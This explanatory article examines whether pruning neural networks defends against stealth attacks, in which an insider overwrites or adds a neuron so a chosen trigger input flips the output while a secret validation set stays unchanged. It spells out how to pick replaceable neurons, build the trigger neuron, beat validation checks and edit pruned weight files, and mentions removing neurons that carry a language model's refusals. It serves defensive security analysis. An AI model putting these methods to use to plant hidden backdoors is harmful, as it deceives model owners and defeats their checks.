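# Does network pruning remove the redundancy that attackers exploit, or leave exploitable units in place?

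## What the question means and where it comes from

An artificial neural network is a computational model made of many simple, connected units. Its behaviour depends on stored numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Network pruning removes some of those weights or units. Engineers prune mostly to save memory and computing time, but pruning also has a less settled use as a security measure. Trained networks often contain units that make no visible difference to the output, and an intruder with access to the stored weights could overwrite one of them with a hidden behaviour. If the owner removes the idle units first, the intruder might have nowhere to put the hidden behaviour. The idea is plausible, but the researchers who proposed it did not test it.

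### Neurons, layers and latent space

Each unit, or neuron, computes a single number. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron with a negative total is silent, meaning it contributes nothing to what comes after it.

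Neurons are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. *Deep Learning* (2018) describes the standard arrangement, in which each neuron receives one number from every neuron in the previous layer and sends one number to every neuron in the next. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a channel corresponds to a neuron. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised training as a search for weights and biases that fit a set of known input-output pairs.

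Suppose a hidden layer has 128 neurons. For each picture, it produces 128 numbers, which define a point in a 128-dimensional space. This is the latent space of the layers that follow, which receive only the point instead of the picture. The points for different pictures may effectively occupy far fewer than 128 dimensions, and the number they occupy is the intrinsic dimension.

### An attacker who edits the weights

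Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, imagined a disgruntled or corrupt member of a software team who can change, add or replace one or a few neurons in a working network. They called this a stealth attack. A follow-up paper, *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021), added other routes an attacker could use: public repositories of trained models, transfer learning (building a new application on someone else's trained network), and cloud firms that train networks for their customers.

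The network's owner keeps a secret validation set, a list of inputs with the original network's outputs, and reruns the inputs to check that the outputs haven't changed. The attacker can edit the network but has never seen this list. In the formal problem of 2020 and 2021, the attacker knows an upper bound on the list's length. The journal version, *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2024), drops that requirement. The attacker also needs a rough estimate of how far the validation points spread in latent space, and an overestimate is enough.

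Two better-known attacks alter the input or the training data instead. An adversarial example is an altered input, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it, that an unaltered network misreads. Data poisoning alters the training data so that the network learns a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger, along with its proper task. Poisoning requires a training run, and the attacker accepts some change in ordinary performance as long as it stays within what the user expects. Tyukin and colleagues stress that a stealth attack needs no retraining and can leave every validation output unchanged.

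### The definition, with numbers

Split the network into two parts. The first part, $\Phi$, turns an input $u$ into a point in latent space, and the second part, $F$, turns that point into an output, for instance the score of one class of picture. The attacker replaces $F$ with an altered version $F_a$ and has a trigger input $u'$ in mind. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and a size $\Delta > 0$, the attack succeeds if

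$$|F(\Phi(u)) - F_a(\Phi(u))| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in the validation set},$$

$$|F(\Phi(u')) - F_a(\Phi(u'))| \ge \Delta.$$

The output changes by at most $\varepsilon$ on any input the owner checks and by at least $\Delta$ on the trigger. These bounds don't depend on whether the original answers were correct. In practice, the attacker wants $\Delta$ large enough that the model assigns the trigger to a different class.

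A single added ReLU neuron can meet both conditions, as a toy example with a two-dimensional latent space shows. The neuron has weights 600 and 800 and a bias of −950, and its output is added to the score for "speed limit". The trigger is a picture of a stop sign that lands at the point (0.6, 0.8), where the neuron outputs 360 + 640 − 950 = 50. If the original network scored this picture 12 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", the "speed limit" score rises to 53 and the classification flips. Three validation inputs land at (0.5, 0.1), (−0.2, 0.7) and (0.8, −0.3). Their values before the ReLU are −570, −510 and −710, so the neuron outputs zero for all three. The attack succeeds with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\Delta = 50$.

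If there were a fourth validation input at (0.7, 0.7), its sum would be 420 + 560 − 950 = 30. The "speed limit" score of an ordinary picture would jump by 30, and the owner would notice. The attacker cannot know where the validation points lie, so they cannot be sure the attack will go unnoticed. Their chances generally improve as the latent space gains dimensions, because a randomly chosen direction in a high-dimensional space is likely to be nearly perpendicular to any given validation point.

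In the toy case, the attacker added a neuron, which changes the shape of the network. An attacker who wants to keep the shape has to overwrite an existing neuron, so the output changes both because the new neuron contributes to it and because the old one no longer does. If the old neuron added 2 to the score of one validation input, the owner sees that score fall by 2 even though the new neuron outputs zero for that input. Losing the old neuron matters in large models too. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) compared edited language models with models in which the same neuron had been set to zero. The missing neuron accounted for most of the extra perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), particularly in later layers.

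The attacker needs a replaceable neuron, meaning one whose removal leaves the network's output on the validation set unchanged or changes it only within a stated margin.

### Three things that go by the name of redundancy

People call a network redundant when some of its neurons do nothing on the tested inputs, when it has spare capacity to learn something extra, or when it can lose parts and still work. Pruning affects each of these properties differently, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion.

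A neuron is idle only relative to a set of inputs. It can be silent on a thousand validation images and still matter for the next one, so removing it is not automatically harmless. Pruning nevertheless targets such neurons. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) describes pruning as the removal of redundant connections or neurons while preserving performance on the target task, and an attacker looking for neurons to overwrite would choose nearly the same ones. If the owner removes every neuron that can go unnoticed, the attacker has to overwrite one that the network is using, and the damage should show up on the validation set. That reasoning assumes structured pruning, which removes whole neurons. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps all the neurons. It could conceivably make matters worse by removing a neuron's outgoing weights but leaving the neuron in place.

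Spare capacity is a property of the network as a whole. Tyukin and colleagues touched on it in 2020 when they considered an easier case for the attacker, who has the validation set and can alter a large part of the network. Such an attacker can simply retrain. Networks are especially exposed if the altered part has more parameters than there are validation inputs and triggers to fit, because a large enough network can fit any finite list of answers, including a false one for the trigger. Pruning reduces the number of parameters, so it might remove the spare capacity needed for an extra behaviour.

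A network can have room for a backdoor, though, without setting any neurons aside for it. Pruning defences often assume that a backdoor sits in neurons that are idle on clean inputs. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the neurons to remove as those sensitive to poisoned inputs and insensitive to clean ones. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a case where this assumption fails. The networks were spiking networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses, and the poisoned training examples kept their correct labels. Pruning removed neurons in order, starting with those least active on clean data, until accuracy had dropped by four percentage points. The backdoor's success rate fell by at most 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did not fall at all in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network. The paper explains that the network had learned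 the trigger with the same neurons that handle normal inputs.

Tolerance to damage is the property that pruning may harm. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) has a neat bound for one version of it. The setting is a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, written as a margin $r$ to which each neuron $j$ contributes an amount $c_j$. An attacker who removes any $K$ neurons leaves a margin of at least

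$$r - \sqrt{K \textstyle\sum_j c_j^2}.$$

Suppose the margin is 1 and the attacker removes four neurons. If a hundred neurons contribute 0.01 each, the square root is 0.2, so at least 0.8 of the margin survives. If four neurons contribute 0.25 each, the square root is 1, so none of the margin is guaranteed to survive, and the attacker can in fact remove all of it. Spreading a behaviour over many neurons therefore protects it, and pruning that concentrates it in fewer neurons would remove some of that protection, whether the damage comes from an attacker or a faulty memory chip.

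Whether pruning makes a network more secure depends on whether the intruder wants to stay hidden or to break things. A fragile network is easier to sabotage, but it is also harder to attack stealthily, because a clumsy overwrite is noticeable at once. In 2021, Tyukin and colleagues found that networks with narrow layers were substantially more fragile to the loss of a neuron.

### Where the recommendation to prune came from

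The 2020 paper does not mention pruning. It says that a major factor in the system's susceptibility is the dimension of the space in which it makes its decisions, and that to catch an edit, the owner might need a validation set whose size grows exponentially with that dimension.

Redundancy became part of the question in 2021, when Tyukin and colleagues asked whether an attacker could replace an existing neuron instead of adding a new one. This usually worked in their experiments. They replaced the neuron in a layer whose outgoing weights had the smallest sum of absolute values. Such a neuron has little influence on the next layer, so its loss is likely to go unnoticed.

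They conclude that the owner could use this ranking to remove the susceptible neurons before the attacker can use them. More generally, they recommend network pruning and low-dimensional latent spaces as part of producing a model, and suggest converting wide layers into deeper, narrower ones that compute the same thing. They also propose making triggers harder to find and hashing the network. A hash is a short fingerprint of the stored weights, which the owner can compare with the fingerprint of a trusted copy. Hashing does not depend on redundancy, and where a trusted copy exists it looks like the more direct defence. Pruning is more useful when there is no such copy, or when the insider altered the weights before anyone took the fingerprint.

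The advice has uneven support. The case for narrower layers rests mainly on theorems in which the attacker's guaranteed chance of success rises with dimension, although the same theorems allow near-certain success at any fixed dimension if the attacker can find triggers accurately enough. The case for pruning rests on how many neurons turned out to be redundant. In one network, Tyukin and colleagues could remove any one of 85 neurons out of 128 without affecting performance on the validation set. They also trained networks with layers of five different widths and recorded how often removing a neuron had no such effect. They did not attack a pruned network, and the journal version repeats the recommendation without adding that experiment. They also acknowledge that they give no conditions under which redundant neurons exist, so their theory does not predict how many a pruned network would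 still have.

### What would count as an answer

The obvious measure is the number of replaceable neurons before and after pruning. This count depends on the validation set, the margin, and whether "unchanged output" means identical numbers or only the same chosen class, which is a looser test. It also considers removing only one neuron at a time. Being able to remove any one of 85 neurons does not mean that all 85 can be removed together, since some may be replaceable only because others remain. Researchers therefore have to recount after each round of pruning.

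A fall in the number of replaceable neurons is encouraging, but the one-neuron attack needs only one. If pruning reduces a layer's replaceable neurons from 85 to five, the owner has gained very little against an attacker who can find one of the five. A stricter measure is whether at least one replaceable neuron remains and whether the attacker's ranking would lead to it. Every layer has a lowest-ranked neuron, however many the owner has already removed. The defence works only if replacing that neuron would now detectably change the results on the validation set.

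The most direct test is to attack both the pruned network and the unpruned original and compare how often the attack succeeds, using the same definition of success, validation set and margin. The attacker should know that the owner has pruned the network and be free to choose a different neuron or trigger in response. Attacks can succeed less often than the counts of replaceable neurons suggest, because the attacker may not find a suitable trigger, or more often, because an attacker who can add a neuron does not need a replaceable one.

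The 2021 recommendation is for the owner to prune before an intruder arrives, whereas *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* describes pruning to remove a backdoor already in the network, sometimes followed by brief retraining on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Success at removing an old backdoor is only weak evidence that the pruned network has no room for a new edit.

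## What pruning and low-dimensional training remove

Only structured pruning removes neurons that an attacker could overwrite. The one-shot methods commonly used on language models, which prune without retraining, remove some of the connections between neurons but leave the neurons in place.

### Choosing which weights to delete

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) divides pruning into two steps. The method first gives each weight an importance score, often using a small sample of inputs called calibration data. It then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The owner chooses the sparsity, which is the share of weights set to zero.

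Take a layer of four neurons, A to D, each of which receives four inputs. Each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron, starting with A:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \\ -0.3 & 0.8 & 0.15 & -0.6 \\ 0.5 & 0.05 & -0.45 & 0.25 \\ 0.12 & -0.4 & 0.08 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

Magnitude pruning uses the absolute value of a weight as its score. At 50% sparsity it deletes the eight smallest weights:

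$$W_{\text{pruned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0 & -0.6 \\ 0.5 & 0 & -0.45 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.4 & 0 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

After pruning, all four neurons remain, each with two of its four inputs. Suppose the biases are zero, the neurons are ReLUs and every input equals 1. Before pruning, the neurons output 1.7, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.15. Afterwards they output 1.6, 0.2, 0.05 and 0. Neuron D now outputs 0 because its weighted sum is −0.05. So unstructured pruning can keep every neuron and make one of them less active, which is the opposite of what an owner concerned about security wants.

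Pruning can even remove all of a unit's inputs. If D's weights had all been ten times smaller, they would have been among the eight smallest, and pruning would have removed them. D's output would then be constant, but D would still have a row in the matrix.

Magnitude pruning ignores the size of the inputs, which turns out to be a serious flaw in language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a few activations in these models are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on a very large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ as

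$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures the size of input $j$ over the calibration data. Suppose the second input to our layer is typically ten times as large as the others. Neuron A's weight of −0.1 now scores 1.0, ahead of 0.9 for its first weight and 0.7 for its third. Wanda keeps the −0.1 and deletes the 0.7.

Wanda also compares each weight only with the other weights into the same neuron, and deletes the same share from every neuron. A neuron cannot lose all its inputs this way, but it can lose all its outputs. Its outgoing weights are incoming weights of the next layer, and Wanda scores each of them by multiplying its size by the size of the neuron's activations. If the neuron was silent on all the calibration data, its outgoing weights all score zero and Wanda deletes them first. The neuron keeps half its incoming weights, but removing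 it would not change the network's output on any input. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result. Exactly silent neurons may be rare in language models, many of which use activation functions that seldom return an exact zero.

The other well-known method is SparseGPT, by Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*. It estimates how much error the deletion of a weight $w_m$ would cause if the other weights into the same neuron could adjust to compensate:

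$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad H = XX^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ records how the inputs vary together on the calibration data. Suppose the first and third inputs to neuron A are always equal. Removing A's third weight, 0.7, then leaves its output unchanged if its first weight rises from 0.9 to 1.6. SparseGPT works through the columns of the weight matrix from left to right and makes such corrections to the weights it has not yet reached. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's if one ignores the correlations between inputs.

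Hardware handles scattered zeros poorly, and *SparseDecoding* (2026) lists the problems as indirect memory access, limited parallelism and scheduling overhead. N:M sparsity is a compromise that keeps N nonzero weights in every group of M. (Some writers count the zeros instead, which makes no difference for the common 2:4 pattern.) Chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta support 2:4, according to *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026). The pruned matrix above already fits this pattern, since each row is one group of four with two zeros. A 2:4 pattern again leaves every neuron in place, with half of its inputs.

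### Deleting whole neurons

Now prune the same layer structurally. One simple score for a neuron is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, which gives 1.9 for A, 1.85 for B, 1.25 for C and 0.95 for D. Deleting C and D removes eight weights, so the sparsity is again 50%. But this time two neurons are left, and each keeps all four inputs. The biases of C and D disappear with them, as do their outgoing weights. (Ranking neurons by outgoing weights, as Tyukin and colleagues did, could pick a different pair.)

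The two results differ in both of the quantities that pruning can change. One is the number of neurons in the attacked layer, any of which the attacker could try to overwrite. The other is the number of inputs each neuron receives, which is the dimension of the space where the attacker has to separate the trigger from the validation points. Deleting C and D halves the number of neurons in their layer but doesn't change how many inputs each remaining neuron receives. The next layer keeps all its neurons, but each now receives two inputs instead of four.

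Structured pruning of real models usually scores units more carefully. Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, compressed a Polish language model by running calibration data through it, ranking neurons by the size of their activations, and removing the least active first. Some backdoor defences use a similar ranking, but the purpose here was to save memory. Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues also removed whole layers. A common way to choose layers is to compare the direction of the activation vector before and after each one, since a layer that barely changes the direction is probably doing little.

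Kinas and colleagues pruned their model from 50 layers to 40 and cut each remaining feed-forward layer (the part of a language model that most resembles our toy layer) from 14,336 neurons to 11,264. This reduced the total number of feed-forward neurons from 716,800 to 450,560, or by 37%. But each remaining neuron still receives 4,096 inputs, because the feed-forward layers read from a shared vector whose width did not change. They also considered an alternative that cut this width to 3,072 and kept all the neurons and layers. Both options are structural pruning, but they would present an attacker with very different networks.

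### What retraining does

Deleting weights usually lowers accuracy, so the remaining weights are traditionally retrained. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021), Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle trained an image classifier until it stopped improving, then repeatedly removed half of the remaining weights and retrained it. Six rounds leave one weight in 64. With unstructured magnitude pruning, ResNet18, a standard network, still classified 82.36% of pictures correctly after six rounds, down from 85.57%. When they instead removed whole filters, each of which produces one channel, accuracy fell from 85.37% to 37.92%. The surviving weights evidently compensate much better for missing connections than for missing channels.

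Their results also bear on how an owner should choose neurons to delete. At every compression rate of fourfold or more, removing filters at random left a more accurate network than removing the filters with the smallest weights. The individual numbers are noisy, since one of the random methods scored higher at 64-fold compression than at 32-fold. Still, the size of a channel's weights looks like a poor guide to whether the network can do without it.

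Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, which is why one-shot methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT became popular. Retraining still helps, though. Wanda at 50% sparsity lowered the average score of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, from 59.99 to 54.21 on seven tasks, and three days of further training on four GPUs brought it back to 58.15. Sun and colleagues held the deleted weights at zero throughout this training. Without that constraint, the weights could grow back.

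Kinas and colleagues retrained the pruned model using distillation, in which it learns to reproduce the original model's full output probabilities, and then trained it on instructions, preferences and reasoning tasks. Their final result therefore reflects all of this training as well as the pruning. The retraining also makes any earlier list of idle neurons out of date, since it may have made some of them active and reduced the activity of others.

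### Size, speed and accuracy

Early results for one-shot pruning looked good. On OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, magnitude pruning did significant damage once it removed more than 10% of the weights. SparseGPT removed half the weights in about four hours on a single GPU, and the average score on five tasks barely changed, going from 70.29 to 70.52. Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger models lose less accuracy at the same sparsity, and they suggest this is because larger models have more parameters than they need. Wanda later came close to SparseGPT on the largest LLaMA model without adjusting the surviving weights.

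Those scores came from fairly short and easy tasks. Lee and colleagues pruned newer models and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, programming and instruction following. On these tasks, Wanda and SparseGPT no longer performed alike. The table gives their averages for one model beside two other results from 2026. The scores come from different benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a row.

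| Source | Model | Pruning | Score before | Score after | Feed-forward neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 2:4 with Wanda | 71.68 | 18.96 | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 2:4 with SparseGPT | 71.68 | 60.27 | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 2:4 on half of the neurons | 71.68 | 70.76 | None |
| *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2:4 by magnitude | 56.28 | 33.70 | None |
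| Kinas and colleagues | Bielik-11B-v3.0 | Neurons and layers, then retraining | 100% (baseline) | 90.1% | 37% |

Lee and colleagues pruned only the feed-forward layers. The third row is their own method, which selects the more important half of the neurons, leaves their weights unchanged and applies 2:4 pruning to the rest. The result depends heavily on which neurons are protected. When they protected the same number but chose them with a score like SparseGPT's, the average fell to 27.79. Apparently, a score that works well for individual weights can rank neurons poorly, even in the same model.

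Training can recover much of what one-shot 2:4 pruning loses. *Reservoir of Importance* describes a method that uses about two billion tokens of text to learn which weights to keep. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AST and CAST, two methods that update the weights while learning the pattern, produce 2:4 versions of LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 with no loss of accuracy.

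The speed gains are smaller than the sparsity suggests. A 2:4 pattern could in theory double the speed of matrix multiplication, but *D²Prune* (2026) measured a speedup of about 1.3 times for the linear layers of LLaMA-2-7B on an NVIDIA A100, and Lee and colleagues got up to 1.2 times for text generation as a whole with their half-pruned model. When a chip processes little data at once, sparse multiplication can be slower than dense multiplication. Structured pruning needs no special hardware because it makes the matrices smaller, and Kinas and colleagues report inference up to 50% faster.

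An owner who prunes for speed thus has good reasons to choose either kind. Only one of them reduces the number of neurons.

### Can an attacker write to a deleted weight?

A weight set to zero still occupies its place in memory. The published code for Wanda writes zeros into the existing matrix and returns a matrix of the same size. An intruder who can edit a file in this dense format can change those zeros to any value. Unstructured pruning in a dense file therefore does not reduce the number of parameters a stealth attack can change. Two of the four weights in our pruned neuron D are zero, but the intruder can still edit all four and the bias.

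Sparse formats impose some limits on an intruder. The compressed 2:4 format stores two weights for each group of four, plus a few bits that give their positions. An intruder can change the stored weights and their positions but cannot add a third nonzero weight to the group, so a neuron with 4,096 inputs can have at most 2,048 nonzero weights. This constrains an attack neuron that needs to use all its inputs, but it may hardly matter if the trigger activates only a few of them. In the CIFAR-10 network of Tyukin and colleagues, an average picture activated about nine of the 128 neurons that fed the attacked layer. If a trigger's activations were as sparse as that, three active inputs would seldom fall in the same group of four.

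For irregular zeros, Frantar and Alistarh mention a format that lists the nonzero weights and marks their positions with a bitmask, one bit per position. An attacker could move a nonzero weight from one position to another in this format too. Adding one is harder, because the list gets longer and everything after the new entry has to shift. If neuron D had lost all its inputs, it would have no entries in the list, and an attacker would have to insert some or take them from another neuron.

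These obstacles only stop an intruder who changes stored numbers in place. An intruder who can replace the whole file can convert the matrix back to the dense format, if the software will load it. They could also restore a neuron that structured pruning deleted, but a check of the network's shape would reveal this because it changes the dimensions of two matrices. Replacing zeros with other values in a dense file doesn't change the network's shape.

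The owner may also fill in the zeros by accident. A common way to retrain a pruned model is to add a small adapter, a separate set of weights whose output is added to that of the original matrix. The zeros survive as long as the adapter stays separate, but merging it into the matrix for convenience generally replaces most of them with small nonzero numbers.

### Two meanings of low-dimensional training

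"Low-dimensional training" sounds like a way to get the low-dimensional latent spaces that Tyukin and colleagues recommend, but the phrase often means something else.

In one sense, the phrase describes a limit on how the parameters can move. Let $\theta_0$ be the list of all $D$ starting parameters. Training in a random subspace means choosing a fixed random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$, and setting

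$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Only the $d$ numbers in $z$ are trainable. A network with a million parameters may have only 100 trainable numbers, each of which changes all the parameters at once. Researchers also use "intrinsic dimension" for the smallest $d$ with which a network can learn its task, which is a property of the training problem rather than of the activations.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) applies a similar idea to one matrix at a time. It keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses

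$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter trains only 65,536. The rank-8 adapters that Sun and colleagues used to repair their pruned LLaMA-7B added about 0.06% to the model's parameters.

Neither technique removes a neuron or an input. The extreme case makes this plain. If the owner trains in zero directions, nothing changes, and the latent space has exactly the dimension it had before. There is also a simple bound for a single layer. Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs to the layer. Before adaptation, its outputs (ahead of the activation function) are the columns of $W_0X$, and afterwards they are the columns of $(W_0 + BA)X$. Adding a matrix of rank $r$ can change the rank of another by at most $r$, so

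$$\text{rank}\big((W_0 + BA)X\big) \ge \text{rank}(W_0X) - r.$$

If the outputs spanned 4,000 dimensions, a rank-8 adapter leaves at least 3,992.

This does not quite rule out an indirect effect. Rank counts every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it. A strong adapter could therefore lower the effective dimension while the rank stayed high, by stretching the activations so much along a few directions that the rest hardly matter. The bound also assumes unchanged inputs, but in a deep network the changes accumulate from layer to layer. Restricting the parameters may therefore lower the intrinsic dimension of the activations in some networks, but the method does not guarantee it, so an owner who relies on this effect would have to measure the activations.

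Low-dimensional training can also mean limiting the dimension of the activations. The simplest way is a narrow layer, which caps the dimension of the next layer's latent space however the owner trains the network. A low-rank layer has a similar effect without reducing the number of neurons. The owner writes the weight matrix as a product $UV$, where $V$ reduces the inputs to $r$ numbers and $U$ expands these to the full width. ReLU can then bend the resulting surface through many more dimensions of the latent space, but the surface itself still has at most $r$ dimensions.

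The number of weights an attacker can set also depends on how the model is stored. If the file keeps $U$ and $V$ separate, each neuron has only $r$ incoming weights to set. If the owner multiplies the two matrices and stores the product, each neuron has a full row of writable weights, and an attacker can overwrite one row with values that don't fit the low-rank structure of the others.

Pruning idle neurons reduces the width of the latent space, but not necessarily its intrinsic dimension. A neuron that is silent on every tested input adds a coordinate that is always zero on those inputs, so deleting it doesn't bring their points any closer together. Deleting it can still block an attack. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes only that coordinate as input and has a slightly negative bias. This second neuron is silent on the entire validation set, but any input that strongly activates the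 idle neuron will serve as a trigger. Pruning the idle neuron prevents this particular attack.

In their experiment on layer width, Tyukin and colleagues gave the attacked layer 400, 100, 75, 25 or 10 neurons, but the layer before it always had 200, so every neuron they removed had received 200 inputs. The experiment therefore tests whether a layer with fewer neurons has fewer to spare, but not the claim in their theorems, which concerns the number of inputs.

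## Theory of how dimension affects an undetected edit

The argument for narrow layers is that, because of the geometry of random directions, an attack neuron is more likely to respond to a validation input when the latent space has fewer dimensions. In 2021, Tyukin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability that the neuron responds to none of the validation inputs. The bound also depends on the attacker's choice of trigger, and a better trigger can make up for a moderately narrower layer.

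### Which inputs activate the added neuron

We rescale the latent space so that every validation point lies within distance 1 of the origin, which keeps the formulas short. To do this, the attacker must know some radius $R$ that contains all the points and divide by it. Tyukin and colleagues note in the journal version that an attacker can compute such a radius from the weights of the earlier layers and the permitted range of pixel values.

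Let $x'$ be the trigger's point in this space. The attacker adds a neuron whose weights point towards $x'$:

$$A(x) = D\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\kappa\big(\langle x, x'\rangle - \tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\lVert x'\rVert^2\big)\Big).$$

Here $\langle x, x'\rangle$ is the dot product of $x$ and $x'$, and $\lVert x'\rVert$ is the length of $x'$. The numbers $\kappa$ and $D$ set the strength of the response, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the threshold. At the trigger $x'$, the dot product is $\lVert x'\rVert^2$, which is above the threshold. If a validation point's dot product with $x'$ is at most $\gamma\lVert x'\rVert^2$, it is at least as far below the threshold as the trigger's is above it, so the neuron outputs zero.

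The toy neuron from the stop-sign example follows this recipe with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa = 1{,}000$ and $D = 1$, and its trigger has length 1.

A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Since no validation point is longer than 1, the neuron is certain to stay silent if

$$\cos(\text{angle between } x \text{ and } x') \le \gamma \lVert x'\rVert.$$

Only points in a cone around the trigger's direction can give the attack away. This cone cuts a cap out of the surface of a sphere. In the toy case, the cap extends arccos(0.9), or about 26 degrees, from the trigger's direction. The input at (0.7, 0.7), which would have given the attack away, is 8 degrees from that direction. A trigger half as long would widen the cap to 63 degrees, so the attacker prefers a trigger far from the origin.

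### From one validation input to all of them

The attacker doesn't know where the validation points are, so they choose the trigger's direction at random. They draw a point from the sphere of radius $\delta$, where $\delta$ is at most 1, and look for an input that lands there. Assume for now that they find one exactly. The probability that a given validation input lies in the cap is the cap's share of the sphere's surface:

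$$p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)}\int_0^{\arccos(\gamma\delta)} \sin^{n-2}\theta\, d\theta.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to fractions, and $n$ is the dimension of the latent space and the number of inputs the attack neuron receives. Dimension matters because the sine of an angle below 90 degrees is less than 1, so a high power of it is tiny. A cap of 26 degrees covers 14% of a circle and 5% of an ordinary sphere, but less than one part in 70 million in 20 dimensions.

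With $M$ validation inputs, the probability that at least one lies in the cap is at most $Mp$, because the probability of several events together never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). The attack therefore succeeds with probability at least $1 - Mp$. Replacing the integral with a simpler and slightly larger expression gives

$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - \frac{M}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n+1)/2)}\,\frac{\big(1-(\gamma\delta)^2\big)^{(n-1)/2}}{\gamma\delta}.$$

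All the randomness comes from the attacker, so the bound holds however the owner chooses the validation inputs, provided the owner doesn't know the trigger.

### What narrowing does to the guarantee

If the owner has 2,500 validation inputs and the attacker uses $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives the following guarantees. A dash marks a negative result, which is useless.

| Dimensions $n$ | Trigger at $\delta = 1/3$ | Trigger at $\delta = 1$ |
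|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 150 | 0.76 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | – | above 0.999 |
| 20 | – | above 0.999 |
| 10 | – | 0.80 |
| 5 | – | – |

Narrowing a layer seems effective against an attacker who keeps the trigger at a third of the radius. The guarantee drops from 0.98 at 200 dimensions to 0.76 at 150, and disappears at 122. But an attacker who can place the trigger at the full radius is still almost certain to succeed in 20 dimensions, so the theorem shows no benefit against that attacker from cutting a layer from 200 neurons to 20.

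Even five dimensions are not the minimum an attacker needs. If the attacker raises $\gamma$ to 0.998, the guarantee at $\delta = 1$ is 0.99. This makes the weights 50 times as large, because for a given response they grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a wide layer the attacker can use a lower $\gamma$ and smaller weights. Narrowing may therefore make an edit easier to spot by inspecting the weights, even if it doesn't make the edit easier to catch by testing. The attacker can partly offset this by shrinking a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and increasing its outgoing weights by the same factor, which leaves its behavior unchanged.

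The bound that Tyukin and colleagues had proved in 2020 was more encouraging for the owner. They drew the trigger from the whole ball instead of from a sphere of chosen radius. For a validation point $x_i$, the unsafe triggers are those with $\gamma\lVert x'\rVert^2 \le \langle x_i, x'\rangle$. Completing the square shows that these triggers fill a ball of radius at most $1/(2\gamma)$, which takes up at most $(1/(2\gamma))^n$ of the volume of the unit ball. This gives

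$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - M\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma}\right)^n.$$

Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the guarantee is always below $1 - M/2^n$. With 2,500 validation inputs, it therefore guarantees nothing at 11 dimensions or fewer, whatever the attacker does. The newer theorem has no such minimum dimension. Every ball of unsafe triggers passes through the origin, so an attacker who keeps the trigger near the outer edge avoids most of each ball.

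### Finding an input that lands in the right place

The attacker chooses a point in latent space but has to supply an input, such as a picture. The theorem therefore assumes input reachability, which means that for every point on the sphere of radius $\delta$, some input maps to a latent point within distance $\alpha\delta$ of it. A smaller $\alpha$ means a more accurate trigger, and $\alpha = 0$ means that some input maps exactly to the chosen point.

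Real layers can easily violate this assumption. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so no input can reach a point with a negative coordinate. In 20 dimensions, only about one in a million points on a sphere around the origin has no negative coordinate.

The second theorem of Tyukin and colleagues partly deals with this by centring the sphere on the latent point of an ordinary picture, called the target. The bound stays the same, and the trigger can look like the target, which helps disguise it. An attacker with several possible targets can try them all and keep the one with the smallest $\alpha$. Some directions may still be unreachable, because a neuron that outputs zero for the target cannot go lower. The attacker can avoid these by searching only the directions in which small changes to the picture move the latent point.

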